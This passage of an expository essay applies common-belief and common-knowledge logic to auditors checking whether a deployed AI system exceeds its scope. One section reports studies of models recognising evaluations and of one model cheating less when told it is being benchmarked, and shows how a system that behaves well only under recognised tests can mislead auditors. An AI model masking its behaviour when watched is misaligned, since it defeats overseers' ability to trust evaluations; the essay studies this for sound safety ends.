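Bonanno and Nehring treat this collapse as a reason to drop one of the assumptions. If the members' caution and the truth of their common beliefs are both common knowledge, any gap between belief and knowledge produces the kind of disagreement that allows unlimited betting. Bonanno and Nehring conclude that common knowledge of the truth of common belief is the least plausible condition, because they see it as a claim about the facts, not a requirement of rationality. A group of one automatically satisfies caution and qualitative agreement, but satisfies this condition only if that person knows everything they believe. Bonanno and Nehring see some appeal in the idea that a group is more reliable than any of its members, but still find the condition implausible.

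Bonanno and Nehring defend caution only in part. In an extension of their example of the philosopher's misspelt name, the philosopher also takes the wrong spelling for granted, until he happens to look at his birth certificate while alone. The other person is now wrong about what is common belief, but nobody has reasoned badly, so rationality cannot always require caution. Bonanno and Nehring find caution reasonable for people who have not yet received any private information. They fully support qualitative agreement, since it restricts beliefs only where those beliefs are themselves common belief, and the philosopher's discovery is not.

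### A test that both auditors trust

A shared test can produce a false common belief in a group that satisfies both conditions Bonanno and Nehring favour. Suppose D runs a well-known test in which the system can leave its authorised scope and nobody seems to be watching. The system passes, and D publishes the result. A and B both treat a pass as conclusive, and neither runs their own test. But the system behaved well because it recognised the test.

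| Actual state | Is r true? | Test result | A and B each consider possible | A and B each cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | yes | pass | clean | masked, clean |
| Clean | no | pass | clean | masked, clean |

The actual state is "masked", but every chain leads to "clean" and stays there. So A and B commonly believe ¬r, which is false. By the self-trust rule, C(C φ ⇒ φ), they also commonly believe that their common beliefs are true, including this one.

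Both auditors are cautious because ¬r is common belief in both states, so each knows that it is common belief. Nobody is wrong in the clean state, so A and B have common belief that there is no error, and qualitative agreement holds. Negative introspection also holds. Only truth of common belief fails, because no chain leads back to the masked state.

A and B could not find the mistake by pooling their evidence, because it would still leave both states possible. They would never bet against each other about r, so a bet would not expose the mistake either. Adding a third auditor who trusted the same test would not help them find it.

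The mistake is to treat a pass as proof of ¬r. If either auditor considered the masked state possible, that auditor would not believe ¬r, and ¬r would not be common belief. Some evaluators do allow for this possibility. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

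### How well models recognise tests

The shared-test case assumes that a system can recognise a test and behaves better when it does. There is good evidence that current models can recognise many tests, but the evidence that they then behave better is mixed.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models could tell evaluations from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, covering both chats and longer tasks in which a model used tools. Each model read transcripts and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the interaction seemed to have arisen naturally. The researchers chose each model's questions from a pool of 20 to bring out as much of that model's ability as they could. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

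They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's newest models each scored higher than the same company's older ones. The scores are known to be biased, because differences between the models that wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like those transcripts seemed. The researchers partly corrected for this.

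The study shows what models can do when asked about a finished transcript. It did not measure whether they wonder about being tested while they work, and their unprompted remarks can be a poor guide to that. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute figures showing that Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Auditors who searched the transcripts for such remarks would have found fewer in the model that was better at recognising tests.

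Some evidence suggests that recognising a test can improve a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

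A study from OpenAI found the opposite pattern. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although they mentioned being evaluated far more often there. Their guesses about what the test measured seemed to matter most. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately. Still, if a test of scope had the same effect, A and B could end up with a false common belief in r rather than in ¬r.

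### What an independent test changes

Suppose B now examines the system in a way that the system does not recognise as a test, finds forbidden actions and comes to believe r. The common belief in ¬r then ends immediately.

But if B keeps the result private, A still believes that ¬r is common belief. This is the two-state example with A and B's roles reversed, and negative introspection fails again. Telling A that a second test is under way may not help. A is certain of ¬r and so expects B to find nothing, unless A thinks a second test could raise a false alarm. For r to become common belief, A has to learn and accept what B found, and each has to be sure that the other has done so.

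A second test also helps only if the system might recognise one test but not the other. Suppose a system that breaks its scope recognises any given test with probability 0.8, behaves well whenever it does, and is caught whenever it doesn't. It passes a single shared test with probability 0.8. If it recognises each test independently, it passes two with probability 0.64 and five with probability 0.33. But if all five tests share the flaw that lets the system recognise them, it still passes all five with probability 0.8.

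Real tests may well share such flaws. Li and colleagues found that models rated transcripts as likely evaluations across benchmark categories, so switching benchmarks may change little. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a model can recognize even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tool responses are inconsistent. Records of the system's behavior in real use avoid that problem, provided that D lets B see them and that they cover the periods when nobody was monitoring the system.

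## How public events create common belief

Suppose an outside tester finds forbidden actions in the system's records and wants D, A and B to share the conclusion that r is true. If the tester emails each of them separately, all three may come to believe r, but each may wonder whether the others have opened the email. If the tester instead reads the report aloud with all three in the room, each has much less reason to doubt that the others have received it. The reading is a public event, one that cannot happen without everyone in the group noticing it and noticing that the others notice. Public events can produce the whole endless list of beliefs at once, without anyone working through the levels one by one.

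### Lewis's conditions

David Lewis explained in *Convention* how a single state of affairs can produce an endless list. Call the state of affairs W. In this case, W is the fact that the tester read a report concluding r to D, A and B together. W "indicates" a claim to someone if having reason to believe W would thereby give that person reason to believe the claim. Namachivayam (2026), in *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge*, states Lewis's three conditions for W to generate common knowledge of r as follows:

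1. Everyone has reason to believe W.
2. W indicates to everyone that r is true.
3. W indicates to everyone that condition 1 holds.

The reading meets all three conditions. D, A and B were in the room, so each has reason to believe W. They trust the tester, so W gives each of them reason to believe r. They also saw each other listening, so anyone with reason to believe W has reason to believe that the others do too. Separate emails fail condition 3, because receiving one gives A no reason to believe that D received one too.

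For the first level of the list, A has reason to believe r because A has reason to believe W and W indicates r to A. For the second level, condition 3 gives A reason to believe that D has reason to believe W. If A can also assume that D would conclude r from W, then A has reason to believe that D has reason to believe r.

If W indicates a claim to everyone, W also indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that claim. Applying this step to r gives the second level, applying it to the second level gives the third, and so on.

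The three conditions are not enough for this step. The listeners must also draw the same conclusions from W and be able to count on each other to do so. Namachivayam finds Lewis "rather opaque" about what he assumed here. Cubitt and Sugden reconstructed Lewis's theory more formally in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003). *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (Bozdag and Roy, 2025) uses a version of Cubitt and Sugden's reconstruction that makes shared standards of reasoning a separate condition.

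Lewis's list contains only reasons to believe, so D, A and B have common belief in r only if they also form the beliefs they have reason to hold.

Lewis also requires the same W for everyone and for every level. Namachivayam considers this stricter than necessary, because each person could have a different true reason for each item on the list. D might rely on the minutes of the meeting and A on a recording. But someone with a separate reason for each level may be unable to combine them into a reason to believe the whole list. Namachivayam therefore also requires that if a claim can become common knowledge, everyone must have some true reason to believe that it can.

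### Announcements as deleted states

In a model, a public announcement deletes every state where the announced claim is false. Take the three-state model of D and A, and add B as someone who has read nothing and therefore considers all three states possible. Announcing r deletes s3, the only state where r is false, along with all links to it. This leaves two states:

| Actual state | Is r true? | D considers possible | A considers possible | B considers possible |
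|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (D and A have read the log) | yes | s1, s2 | s1 | s1, s2 |
| s2 (only D has read the log) | yes | s1, s2 | s2 | s1, s2 |

No chain can now reach a state where r is false, so r is common belief among D, A and B. D still does not know whether A has read the log, but A now believes r either way.

A private email to A would require more states, not fewer. D would have to consider at least one state where A received the email and one where A did not, and a chain through the second could still lead to s3.

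Announcing a truth does not always make it common belief. Suppose s2 is the actual state and the tester announces, "r is true, but A does not believe it yet." The announcement is false at s1, where A believes r, and at s3, where r is false, so only s2 remains. As a result, A now believes r, and the announcement, which was true when the tester made it, is now false.

### Telling people what they already believe

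At s1, D and A both believed r before the announcement. People can learn something from hearing a claim they all already believe, as the muddy children puzzle shows. In Fagin and colleagues' version, some children have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy. He then repeatedly asks if any of them knows whether their own forehead is muddy. The children reason perfectly, tell the truth and answer at the same time.

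Suppose there are three children, Alice, Bob and Charlie, and only Alice and Bob are muddy. Each child can see at least one muddy forehead, so they all know the father's claim before he makes it. But Alice does not know that Bob knows it. Her own forehead might be clean, in which case Bob would see two clean foreheads and would consider it possible that nobody is muddy:

Alice and Bob muddy → (Alice's link) → only Bob muddy → (Bob's link) → nobody muddy

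There are eight possible states, one for each combination of muddy and clean foreheads. The father's statement and the children's answers delete all but one of them:

| Who is muddy | What deletes the state |
|---|---|
| Nobody | The father's statement |
| Exactly one child | Everyone answers "no" to the first question |
| Alice and Charlie, Bob and Charlie, or all three | Alice and Bob answer "yes" to the second question, and Charlie answers "no" |
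| Alice and Bob | Nothing (this is the actual state) |

If only one child were muddy, that child would see two clean foreheads and answer "yes" to the first question. Nobody does, so the children rule out every state with one muddy child. Alice had been unsure whether only Bob was muddy or both of them were, and now she knows that both are. Bob reasons the same way, and they both answer "yes" to the second question. Charlie still cannot tell whether two or three children are muddy. But if all three were muddy, Alice and Bob would have been as unsure as he was, so he can infer from their answers that his forehead is clean.

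Without the father's statement, the state where nobody is muddy would remain possible. A single muddy child would then have no reason to answer "yes", so the first round of answers would rule out no states. Fagin and colleagues prove that the children would keep answering "no" however often their father asked.

They also show that if k children are muddy, then before the father speaks, "everyone knows that everyone knows ... that at least one child is muddy" holds for k − 1 levels but not for k. The muddy children need k levels to solve the puzzle, and the father's statement makes the fact known at every level. This is a good reason to read out an audit finding even when everyone in the meeting has already accepted it.

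The father could not achieve the same effect by telling each child privately. Fagin and colleagues then imagine that each child has secretly hidden microphones on the others. Every child now knows that all the others have heard the father, but they still lack common knowledge because none of them knows about the others' microphones. By Fagin and colleagues' count of levels, the microphones would still be enough for Alice and Bob, since two muddy children need only two levels, but three muddy children would need a third.

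### What the listeners must share

The puzzle assumes it is already common knowledge among the children that they all hear their father, trust him and reason well. Fagin and colleagues give an example with three muddy children, Alice, Bob and Charlie. If Alice thinks that Bob may think that Charlie did not hear the father's statement, she cannot answer "yes" to the third question, even if Charlie did hear it and Bob knows that he did.

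An audit meeting can leave everyone believing r without making r common belief. For example, B may have joined by telephone, leaving A unsure whether the line was working. Or D may trust the tester while A suspects that D does not.

The listeners must also understand the report in the same way. Suppose it states that the tester found "no violations in monitored sessions". D may take this to mean that the system is safe, while A notices that it does not settle whether r is true, since r concerns unmonitored behaviour. They may then hold different beliefs about the system, each assuming that the other agrees.

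Finally, the listeners must know the rule the speaker uses to decide what to report. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) shows why with an example in which two agents, a and b, must agree on a number. One starts with 0 and the other with 1, and they exchange these numbers over a reliable channel, so both become common knowledge. Agent a then chooses the smaller number but does not announce the choice.

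If b does not know that a always chooses the smaller number, b cannot tell what a chose. If b knows this rule but a does not know that b knows it, a does not know that b knows the choice. The same holds at every further level of knowledge about what the other knows. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that, in this example, a's choice is common knowledge if and only if a's rule is.

Announcing the choice would not remove the need for a rule. If A says "r", that is evidence for r only to listeners who know A wouldn't say it unless A's tests supported it. Likewise, if A publishes a report only after finding violations, a month without a report is evidence against r only to people who know this policy.

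Sometimes a few levels are enough. Sierra Miranda and Studer discuss the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and work together to lay cards in order from 1 to 5. Player a sees that b has a 1 and that c, who plays after b, has a 2. Instead of telling b about the 1, a tells c about the 2. If b knows a's strategy, b can infer from this hint that she has a 1, and both cards get played with only one hint. To give the hint safely, a must know that b knows a's strategy, but no higher level of knowledge is necessary.

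### When the report contradicts a certainty

Deleting states works only if every listener considered the announced claim possible. In the two-state example, B has read only a clean summary and considers only β possible, where r is false. Announcing r deletes β and leaves B with no possible states. B then believes every claim, because B has no possible state in which a claim is false. B therefore believes both r and ¬r, which violates rule D, the consistency rule. In the model, r is still common belief, but only because B believes everything.

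A real auditor would probably either dismiss the report or change their mind. If B dismisses it, B still believes ¬r, so r is not even a mutual belief. To represent B changing their mind, a model has to include states that B considers implausible but that B's evidence does not rule out, such as α, where r is true. Once the announcement deletes β, B can consider α plausible and believe r. Logicians describe such changes with epistemic-plausibility models, which rank states by how plausible each agent finds them.

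The others must also expect B to change their mind. Suppose A and B believe ¬r because they both trusted the test. They then hear a report that the system recognised the test and that r is true. Each may accept the report privately but suspect that the other still trusts the test. In that case, both believe r, but they don't have common belief in it.

### Belief based on what each person last saw

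A group can reach common belief even if its members never see the evidence together. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2024) studies agents who keep believing what they last saw unless they have evidence that it has changed. In the paper's example, a box contains the number 2. Agents a and b can look inside, but not at the same time, and each can see when the other is looking. Agent a looks and sees 2. While nobody is looking, a hidden agent changes the number to 1. Then b looks and sees 1.

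Now a believes that n is 2 and that b saw 2 as well, while b believes that n is 1 and that a believes this too. Each is wrong about the other, and a is also wrong about the number. But at every level they believe that n is less than 3, so they have a common belief that n is less than 3. It never becomes common knowledge, because in this model an agent knows the number only while looking at it.

In the audit, n might be the number of unresolved violations in a log that only one auditor can open at a time. A and B would have common belief that there were fewer than three unresolved violations, but they would not have common belief about the exact number.

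Hu and colleagues built a planning program that searches for sequences of actions that lead to such beliefs. In one problem, it found a four-step plan after which a believes that "n is 2" is common belief and b believes that "n is 1" is common belief. The program works out how each agent sees the events, then how each agent thinks the others see them, and repeats this until nothing new appears, so it doesn't have to check infinitely many levels. In the tests this took between 1.65 and 3.5 rounds on average, although the worst case grows exponentially.

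Another set of problems involves four agents who start in the same room, can move to a second room, and can share a secret or lie about it. One agent could turn the secret into common belief in one step, by sharing it. Making everyone believe the secret without creating common belief took four steps. Making everyone also believe that everyone believed it, still without common belief, took six. Anything said while everyone is in the same room is public, so sharing the secret without creating common belief takes extra steps.

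These beliefs can easily go out of date. If D changes the system without telling anyone, A and B may still share a common belief about the version they tested.

### Programs that read each other's code

Programs that can read each other's code may not need an announcement. Suppose that A and B are auditing programs that can pause the deployed system, and that each pauses it if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that both will pause the system, even though each seems to be waiting for the other.

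We assume both programs search for proofs in the same formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. The notation □φ means "the system proves φ". The system can express claims about its own proofs because sentences and proofs can be coded as numbers. By Löb's theorem, if the system proves □φ ⇒ φ, then it proves φ.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. For any φ, there is a sentence ψ that the formal system proves to be equivalent to □ψ ⇒ φ. If ψ has a proof, then so do □ψ ⇒ φ and □ψ, and therefore so does φ. This reasoning can be formalized in the system, so the system proves □ψ ⇒ □φ. If it also proves □φ ⇒ φ, then it proves □ψ ⇒ φ, which is equivalent to ψ. It therefore proves ψ, then □ψ, and finally φ.

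Now let a mean "A pauses the system" and b mean "B pauses the system". From the programs' code, the formal system proves □b ⇒ a and □a ⇒ b. The rest takes five steps:

1. Suppose □(a ∧ b).
2. A proof of a ∧ b gives a proof of each part, so □a and □b.
3. By the programs' rules, □b gives a, and □a gives b.
4. The formal system can follow steps 1 to 3, so it proves □(a ∧ b) ⇒ (a ∧ b).
5. By Löb's theorem, it proves a ∧ b.

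Each program can therefore find a proof that the other will pause the system, so both pause it. Real programs have to stop searching eventually, so the argument applies to them only with a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, and only if the limit is high enough.

The result can also become common belief. Suppose A and B believe everything the formal system proves, and the system proves this about them. Since the system proves a ∧ b, it also proves that both believe a ∧ b, that both believe that they both believe it, and so on. In *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge*, Gorbow (2025) develops a theory with an axiom of this kind and uses self-reference to define common belief within the theory. Gorbow then uses a technique based on Löb's theorem to prove that any two notions that fit the definition are equivalent.

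Unlike KD45 agents, such programs cannot safely believe "if I believe φ, then φ is true" for every φ. If a program believes exactly what its formal system proves, then by Löb's theorem, holding that belief for every φ would make it believe every φ. KD45 avoids the problem because its language has no self-referential sentences like ψ.

The same derivation has a worse result if the programs share opinions instead of acting together. Suppose each program accepts r if it can prove that the other accepts r. Let a now mean "A accepts r" and b mean "B accepts r". All five steps still work, so both programs accept r although neither has examined any evidence. The derivation doesn't depend on whether r is true, so if the programs follow the same rule for ¬r, they accept ¬r too.

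With the pause, the proof makes its conclusion true because the programs act on it. But accepting r has no effect on whether the system breaks its scope. To avoid the problem, at least one program must accept r only on evidence about the system. If A accepts r only when its own test records a forbidden action, and B defers to A, then B can accept r only by proving that A's test recorded one. Letting A accept r either on evidence or by deferring to B would not be enough, because the derivation would still work.

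### Whether real events produce every level

*Common knowledge revisited* describes a paradox in which agreement and coordinated action require common knowledge, but nobody can achieve it in practice. Fagin and colleagues explain that in many practical settings, people cannot all come to understand an announcement at the same moment. Lederman argues that people can lack common knowledge and common belief even about something in plain view.

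In his example, two contestants on a game show can see each other's faces and a sapling on the stage, but they cannot speak or see each other's buttons. If the sapling is taller than 6 inches and both press their buttons, they win $1,000,000. Anyone who presses alone, or presses when the sapling is too short, pays $10,000. The sapling is 5 feet 10 inches tall, so both should obviously press.

Suppose two contestants each estimate a sapling's height to within 6 inches, and each expects the other's estimate to be within 1 inch of their own. Both estimate 70 inches. The first thinks the second may have estimated 69 inches. A contestant who had estimated 69 would think the other may have estimated 68, and so on. After 58 such steps, the chain reaches a contestant who estimates 12 inches and therefore thinks the sapling may be only 6 inches tall. So "the sapling is taller than 6 inches" is not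 common knowledge.

Lederman argues that the chain could stop at some height only if people's estimates were extremely precise just above it. If it stopped at 7 inches, people would have to recognise reliably that a sapling of 7.00001 inches was taller than 7 inches.

The contestants might still have common belief if each assumed that the other's estimate matched their own. But Lederman points out that cautious contestants, who believe only what they know, would press their buttons too. He prefers the explanation that people have often seen others act together after public events, so they expect others to do so again.

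People who hear a report read aloud may have to estimate how well others heard it, even though they don't have to estimate its conclusion as they would a height. If they judge this by how loud the reader's voice seemed, and their impressions differ slightly, a similar chain could lead from a clear voice to an inaudible one. One listener may think that a second heard a slightly quieter voice, and that the second may think a third heard one quieter still, and so on.

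Lederman also considers the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's remark that there is no problem in having infinitely many unspoken beliefs. Most people believe that no human weighs more than 2,001 pounds, or 2,002, and so on. Stalnaker thinks it would be harder to hold six levels of belief and lack the seventh, because this would require representing a very subtle distinction. Lederman doubts that people must represent every possibility their beliefs leave open. He has never thought about most of the possible numbers of stars, yet his beliefs leave many of them open. Even if Stalnaker is right that people can hold infinitely many beliefs, the sapling example concerns whether they have the evidence for them.

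Bozdag and Roy accept that this kind of chain rules out common knowledge, but argue that the fact can still be public in Lewis's sense. They discuss a later version of the example, in which contestants judge whether a 300 cm mast is taller than 100 cm. A contestant can consider it possible that the mast is slightly shorter than it looks without having reason to believe that it is. The chain consists only of such possibilities, so the contestants can still have reason to believe at every level that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

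This is a good reply to the claim that nothing is ever public, but it does not restore common belief in the KD45 sense, because a chain still leads to a mast that is too short. Bozdag and Roy also assume without argument that the contestants' shared view of the stage meets Lewis's conditions.

For D, A and B, the level at which common belief fails may matter more than whether it fails. With separate emails, it can fail at the second level. In the sapling example it fails at the 59th, and it is hard to think of a decision by three examiners that depends on a level that high.

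## What happens when messages can be lost

D, A and B cannot always meet, and an email about a finding may never arrive. How much that matters depends on what they want to do together. Suppose they are considering whether to pause the deployed system together. Each party gains g if all three pause, loses c if it pauses and another party does not, and gets 0 if it continues. The loss c might be a client for an auditor who withdraws approval alone, or customers for a developer who pauses alone.

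A party that gives probability x to both others pausing expects to gain xg − (1 − x)c by pausing. Pausing therefore pays only if:

x ≥ c / (g + c)

For g = 1 and c = 9, the threshold is 0.9. It falls to 0.5 if c is 1 and rises to 0.99 if c is 99. Everyone does best to pause if they expect the others to pause, and to continue if they expect the others to continue, so the payoffs alone do not determine which happens.

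### Acknowledgements of acknowledgements

Some parties may refuse to take any risk of pausing alone. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, study this case through the coordinated attack problem, which Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack at the same time, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. Even if the messenger gets through every time, the generals never attack.

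D and A face the same problem if they have to arrange a pause by email. D writes, "Let's pause at noon." D cannot tell whether the email arrived, and A would not pause without it, so D will not pause yet. A sends an acknowledgement but cannot tell whether it arrived, and A knows that D will not pause without it. D can acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then D cannot tell whether that message arrived.

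If any set of rules guarantees that D and A only ever pause together, and that neither pauses if no email arrives, then they never pause at all. Suppose they did, and take a case in which they pause after the fewest emails have arrived. The sender of the last of these emails cannot tell whether it arrived, and so would pause even if it had not. The other party would then have to pause too. They would therefore pause after one fewer email, which contradicts the choice of case.

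Halpern and Moses explain the failure in terms of common knowledge. Suppose the rules work and D pauses. D would pause in every state that it cannot tell from the actual one, and A would pause in each of those states too, because the rules work. D therefore knows that both are pausing, and A knows it by the same argument. So whenever both are pausing, both know it, and the induction rule makes any claim with this property common knowledge whenever it is true.

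Emails that may fail cannot produce this common knowledge. Suppose n emails have arrived in an exchange where each email answers the one before. The sender of the last one considers it possible that only n − 1 arrived. In that state, the sender of the email before it considers it possible that only n − 2 arrived, and so on:

n arrived → n − 1 arrived → ... → none arrived

Nobody pauses in the last state, so "both are pausing" is not common knowledge in the first. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that over such a channel, a claim is common knowledge at a given time only if it would have been common knowledge then even if no message had arrived. Each delivered email adds at most one level of knowledge. No finite number of levels is enough here, unlike in the muddy children puzzle, where some finite number always is.

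The theorem still allows some things to become common knowledge. If D and A share a clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. They could therefore meet once and agree to pause the system every 1 January, without needing any further messages. But they cannot react together, with certainty, to something that only one of them has found.

Common belief is easier to reach than common knowledge because it can rest on a mistake. Suppose D takes for granted that emails arrive, and A takes for granted that D does. Once A has read D's email, they have common belief that both have the plan. But if the email had been lost, D would be just as certain and would pause alone.

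### Emails that arrive at an uncertain time

Guaranteed delivery does not solve the problem if the arrival time is uncertain. Suppose every email from D to A arrives either at once or after exactly one minute, and both parties know this. D sends a report at 12:00 but does not write the time on it.

D can't be sure that A has the report until 12:01. A does not know when D sent it. If the report took a minute to arrive, A received it at 12:01 and must allow that D sent it only then, in which case D would not be sure of its arrival until 12:02. D doesn't know how long the report took, so D must wait until 12:02 to know that A knows that D knows that A has it. Halpern and Moses show that every further round of "D knows that A knows" takes another minute. After an hour D and A have completed 60 rounds, but they never complete all of them. If the uncertainty is a nanosecond instead of a minute,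 the rounds pass much faster, but D and A still never complete them all.

The uncertainty causes this, not the delay. If every email took exactly one minute, it would be common knowledge at 12:01 that D had sent the report. If D and A share a clock and D writes "sent at 12:00" on the report, both also know at 12:01 that it must have arrived, and that the other knows this. In both cases, D's and A's information changes at the same moment. Common knowledge requires this because nobody can know that a claim is common knowledge before the others do.

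Real clocks and networks are never exact. Halpern and Moses prove that any such imprecision prevents new facts from becoming common knowledge while the system runs.

Common knowledge is out of reach when messages can be lost, but not because it requires endless levels of "everyone knows". *Common knowledge revisited* cites a proof that when each agent can be in only finitely many internal states, common knowledge is equivalent to some finite number of these levels. Agents therefore can't reach that finite number either.

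The same paper suggests a practical test for when to ignore the imprecision. Suppose each muddy child needs between 8 and 10 milliseconds to take in what the father says. The children still give the right answers, so a model in which they hear him simultaneously is good enough unless the task requires them to answer at exactly the same instant. By this test, D and A can treat an email that always arrives within minutes as a public event if they only need to have paused by the end of the day. They can't treat an email that may never arrive this way, since no choice of time unit makes it reliable.

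### The email game

Most parties would accept a small risk of pausing alone. But *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that a joint pause may be impossible even with a threshold of 0.9 and an email system that loses only 5% of its messages.

In a version with two parties, D and A, the claim r is true with probability 0.5, and only D finds out whether it is. If r is false, continuing is best whatever the other party does. If r is true, the pause payoffs apply, with g = 1 and c = 9. In that case D's computer automatically emails A's, and each computer automatically answers every email it gets. Each email is lost with probability 0.05, so the exchange eventually stops. Each party then sees how many emails its own computer has sent and decides whether to pause.

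| Emails sent in total | Is r true? | Probability | D considers possible | A considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0.500 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 (D's email failed) | yes | 0.025 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| 2 (A's reply failed) | yes | 0.024 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 (D's second email failed) | yes | 0.023 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| 4 (A's second reply failed) | yes | 0.021 | 3, 4 | 4, 5 |

Suppose D has sent one email and received no reply. Either the email failed, which has probability 0.05, or it arrived and the reply failed, which has probability 0.95 × 0.05. The probability that D's own email failed is therefore:

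0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 1 / (2 − 0.05) ≈ 0.51

The same calculation applies to every later email that gets no reply. Whoever sent it gives probability 0.51 to its having failed.

D continues if r is false. If A has received nothing, A gives probability 0.95 to r being false, and continues. If D has sent one email without a reply, D gives probability 0.51 to A having received nothing, in which case A continues. D therefore gives at most 0.49 to A pausing, which is less than 0.9, so D continues. If A has replied once and heard nothing more, A gives 0.51 to the reply having failed, in which case D continues, so A continues too. The same argument applies at every later step, so D does not pause even after sending 100 emails and receiving 99 replies. By then, "everyone knows that everyone knows ... that r is true" holds for at least 198 levels.

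This result seems absurd because the decision depends on more levels of belief than anyone could keep track of. The argument does assume a lot, since each party must expect the other to reason in this way, and to expect the same in return, all the way down to the case where A has received nothing. If D thinks, for whatever reason, that A is at least 90% likely to pause after ten confirmations, then D should pause. People probably would think so, but two auditing programs that both follow the calculation exactly, and know this about each other, would not. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result also holds when the game's artificial timing of messages is made more realistic, and in groups of more than two players who hold public meetings but never all meet at once.

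### How confirmations make things worse

A single email would have been enough if A's computer never sent confirmations. D would then give probability 0.95 to the email's arrival, which is above the threshold, so D could pause whenever r is true and A could pause whenever the email arrives. When r is true, D would pause alone 5% of the time, but D's expected gain would still be 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5.

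The parties can also agree on a larger fixed number of emails, after which the computers stop. The sender of the last email then expects no reply, so silence is not a bad sign and the sender still gives 0.95 to its arrival. But the pause depends on more emails, so the extra ones reduce the chance of a joint pause:

| Emails allowed | When D pauses | When A pauses | Both pause, if r is true | Only one pauses, if r is true |
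|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r is true | D's email arrives | 0.950 | 0.050 (D) |
| 2 | A's reply arrives | D's email arrives | 0.903 | 0.048 (A) |
| 3 | A's reply arrives | D's second email arrives | 0.857 | 0.045 (D) |
| No limit | never | never | 0 | 0 |

When replies are automatic, the lack of a reply is evidence that a message was lost. If D gets no reply to the first email, D's confidence that it arrived falls from 0.95 to 0.49. In the unlimited exchange, one of the two always ends up with this kind of doubt about their last message.

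*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) gives a more extreme example. Suppose r is 95% likely from the start and neither party has any further information. Both give r probability 0.95, both are certain that the other does, and so on. Now suppose D finds out whether r is true, and the computers exchange emails as before. Both parties then have more information, but each knows less about what the other thinks. However long the exchange lasts, they never again have a shared belief of this kind, even at probability one half.

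An outside tester can avoid the problem by emailing both parties directly. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) studies a game in which a mediator informs both players in the same way. If messages fail rarely enough for the payoffs at stake, the players can coordinate on the risky action even though the game is at most mutual knowledge between them. In the pause example, if the tester emails the report to D and A and each copy fails with probability 0.05, a party who has the report assigns probability 0.95 to the other having it too, so both can pause.

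### Common p-belief

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) develops the notion of common p-belief, which separates the cases where pausing works from those where it does not. An agent p-believes a claim if the agent gives it probability at least p. An event is a set of states, and it is p-evident if everyone p-believes it in every state it contains. A claim is common p-belief at a state if that state belongs to a p-evident event and everyone p-believes the claim in every state of that event.

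This definition again produces an endless list. Suppose F is a p-evident event and everyone p-believes r throughout F. In any state of F, everyone gives F probability at least p, so everyone also p-believes that everyone p-believes r. Repeating the step gives every further level. Morris credits Monderer and Samet with the proof that the list and the definition are equivalent. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (2016) points out that using events is more practical when there are finitely many states, because one only has to find a suitable set of them instead of working through an infinite hierarchy.

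Suppose a conclusive report that r is true is sent to two readers and reaches each independently with probability q = 0.9. Anyone without the report gives r a probability below 0.9. Let F be the event that both readers have the report. When F occurs, each reader is certain of having the report and believes with probability 0.9 that the other has it too. Each therefore gives F probability 0.9, so F is 0.9-evident. Both are also certain of r, so r is common 0.9-belief whenever F occurs.

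With ten readers, each reader who has the report assigns a probability of only 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to all nine others having it. Even if all ten copies arrive, r is not common 0.9-belief, because no reader is confident enough that everyone else received a copy. Restoring common 0.9-belief requires q⁹ to be at least 0.9, so q must be at least about 0.988.

| Readers | Probability a reader gives to all others having the report, if q = 0.9 | q needed for common 0.9-belief |
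|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.949 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.974 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.988 |

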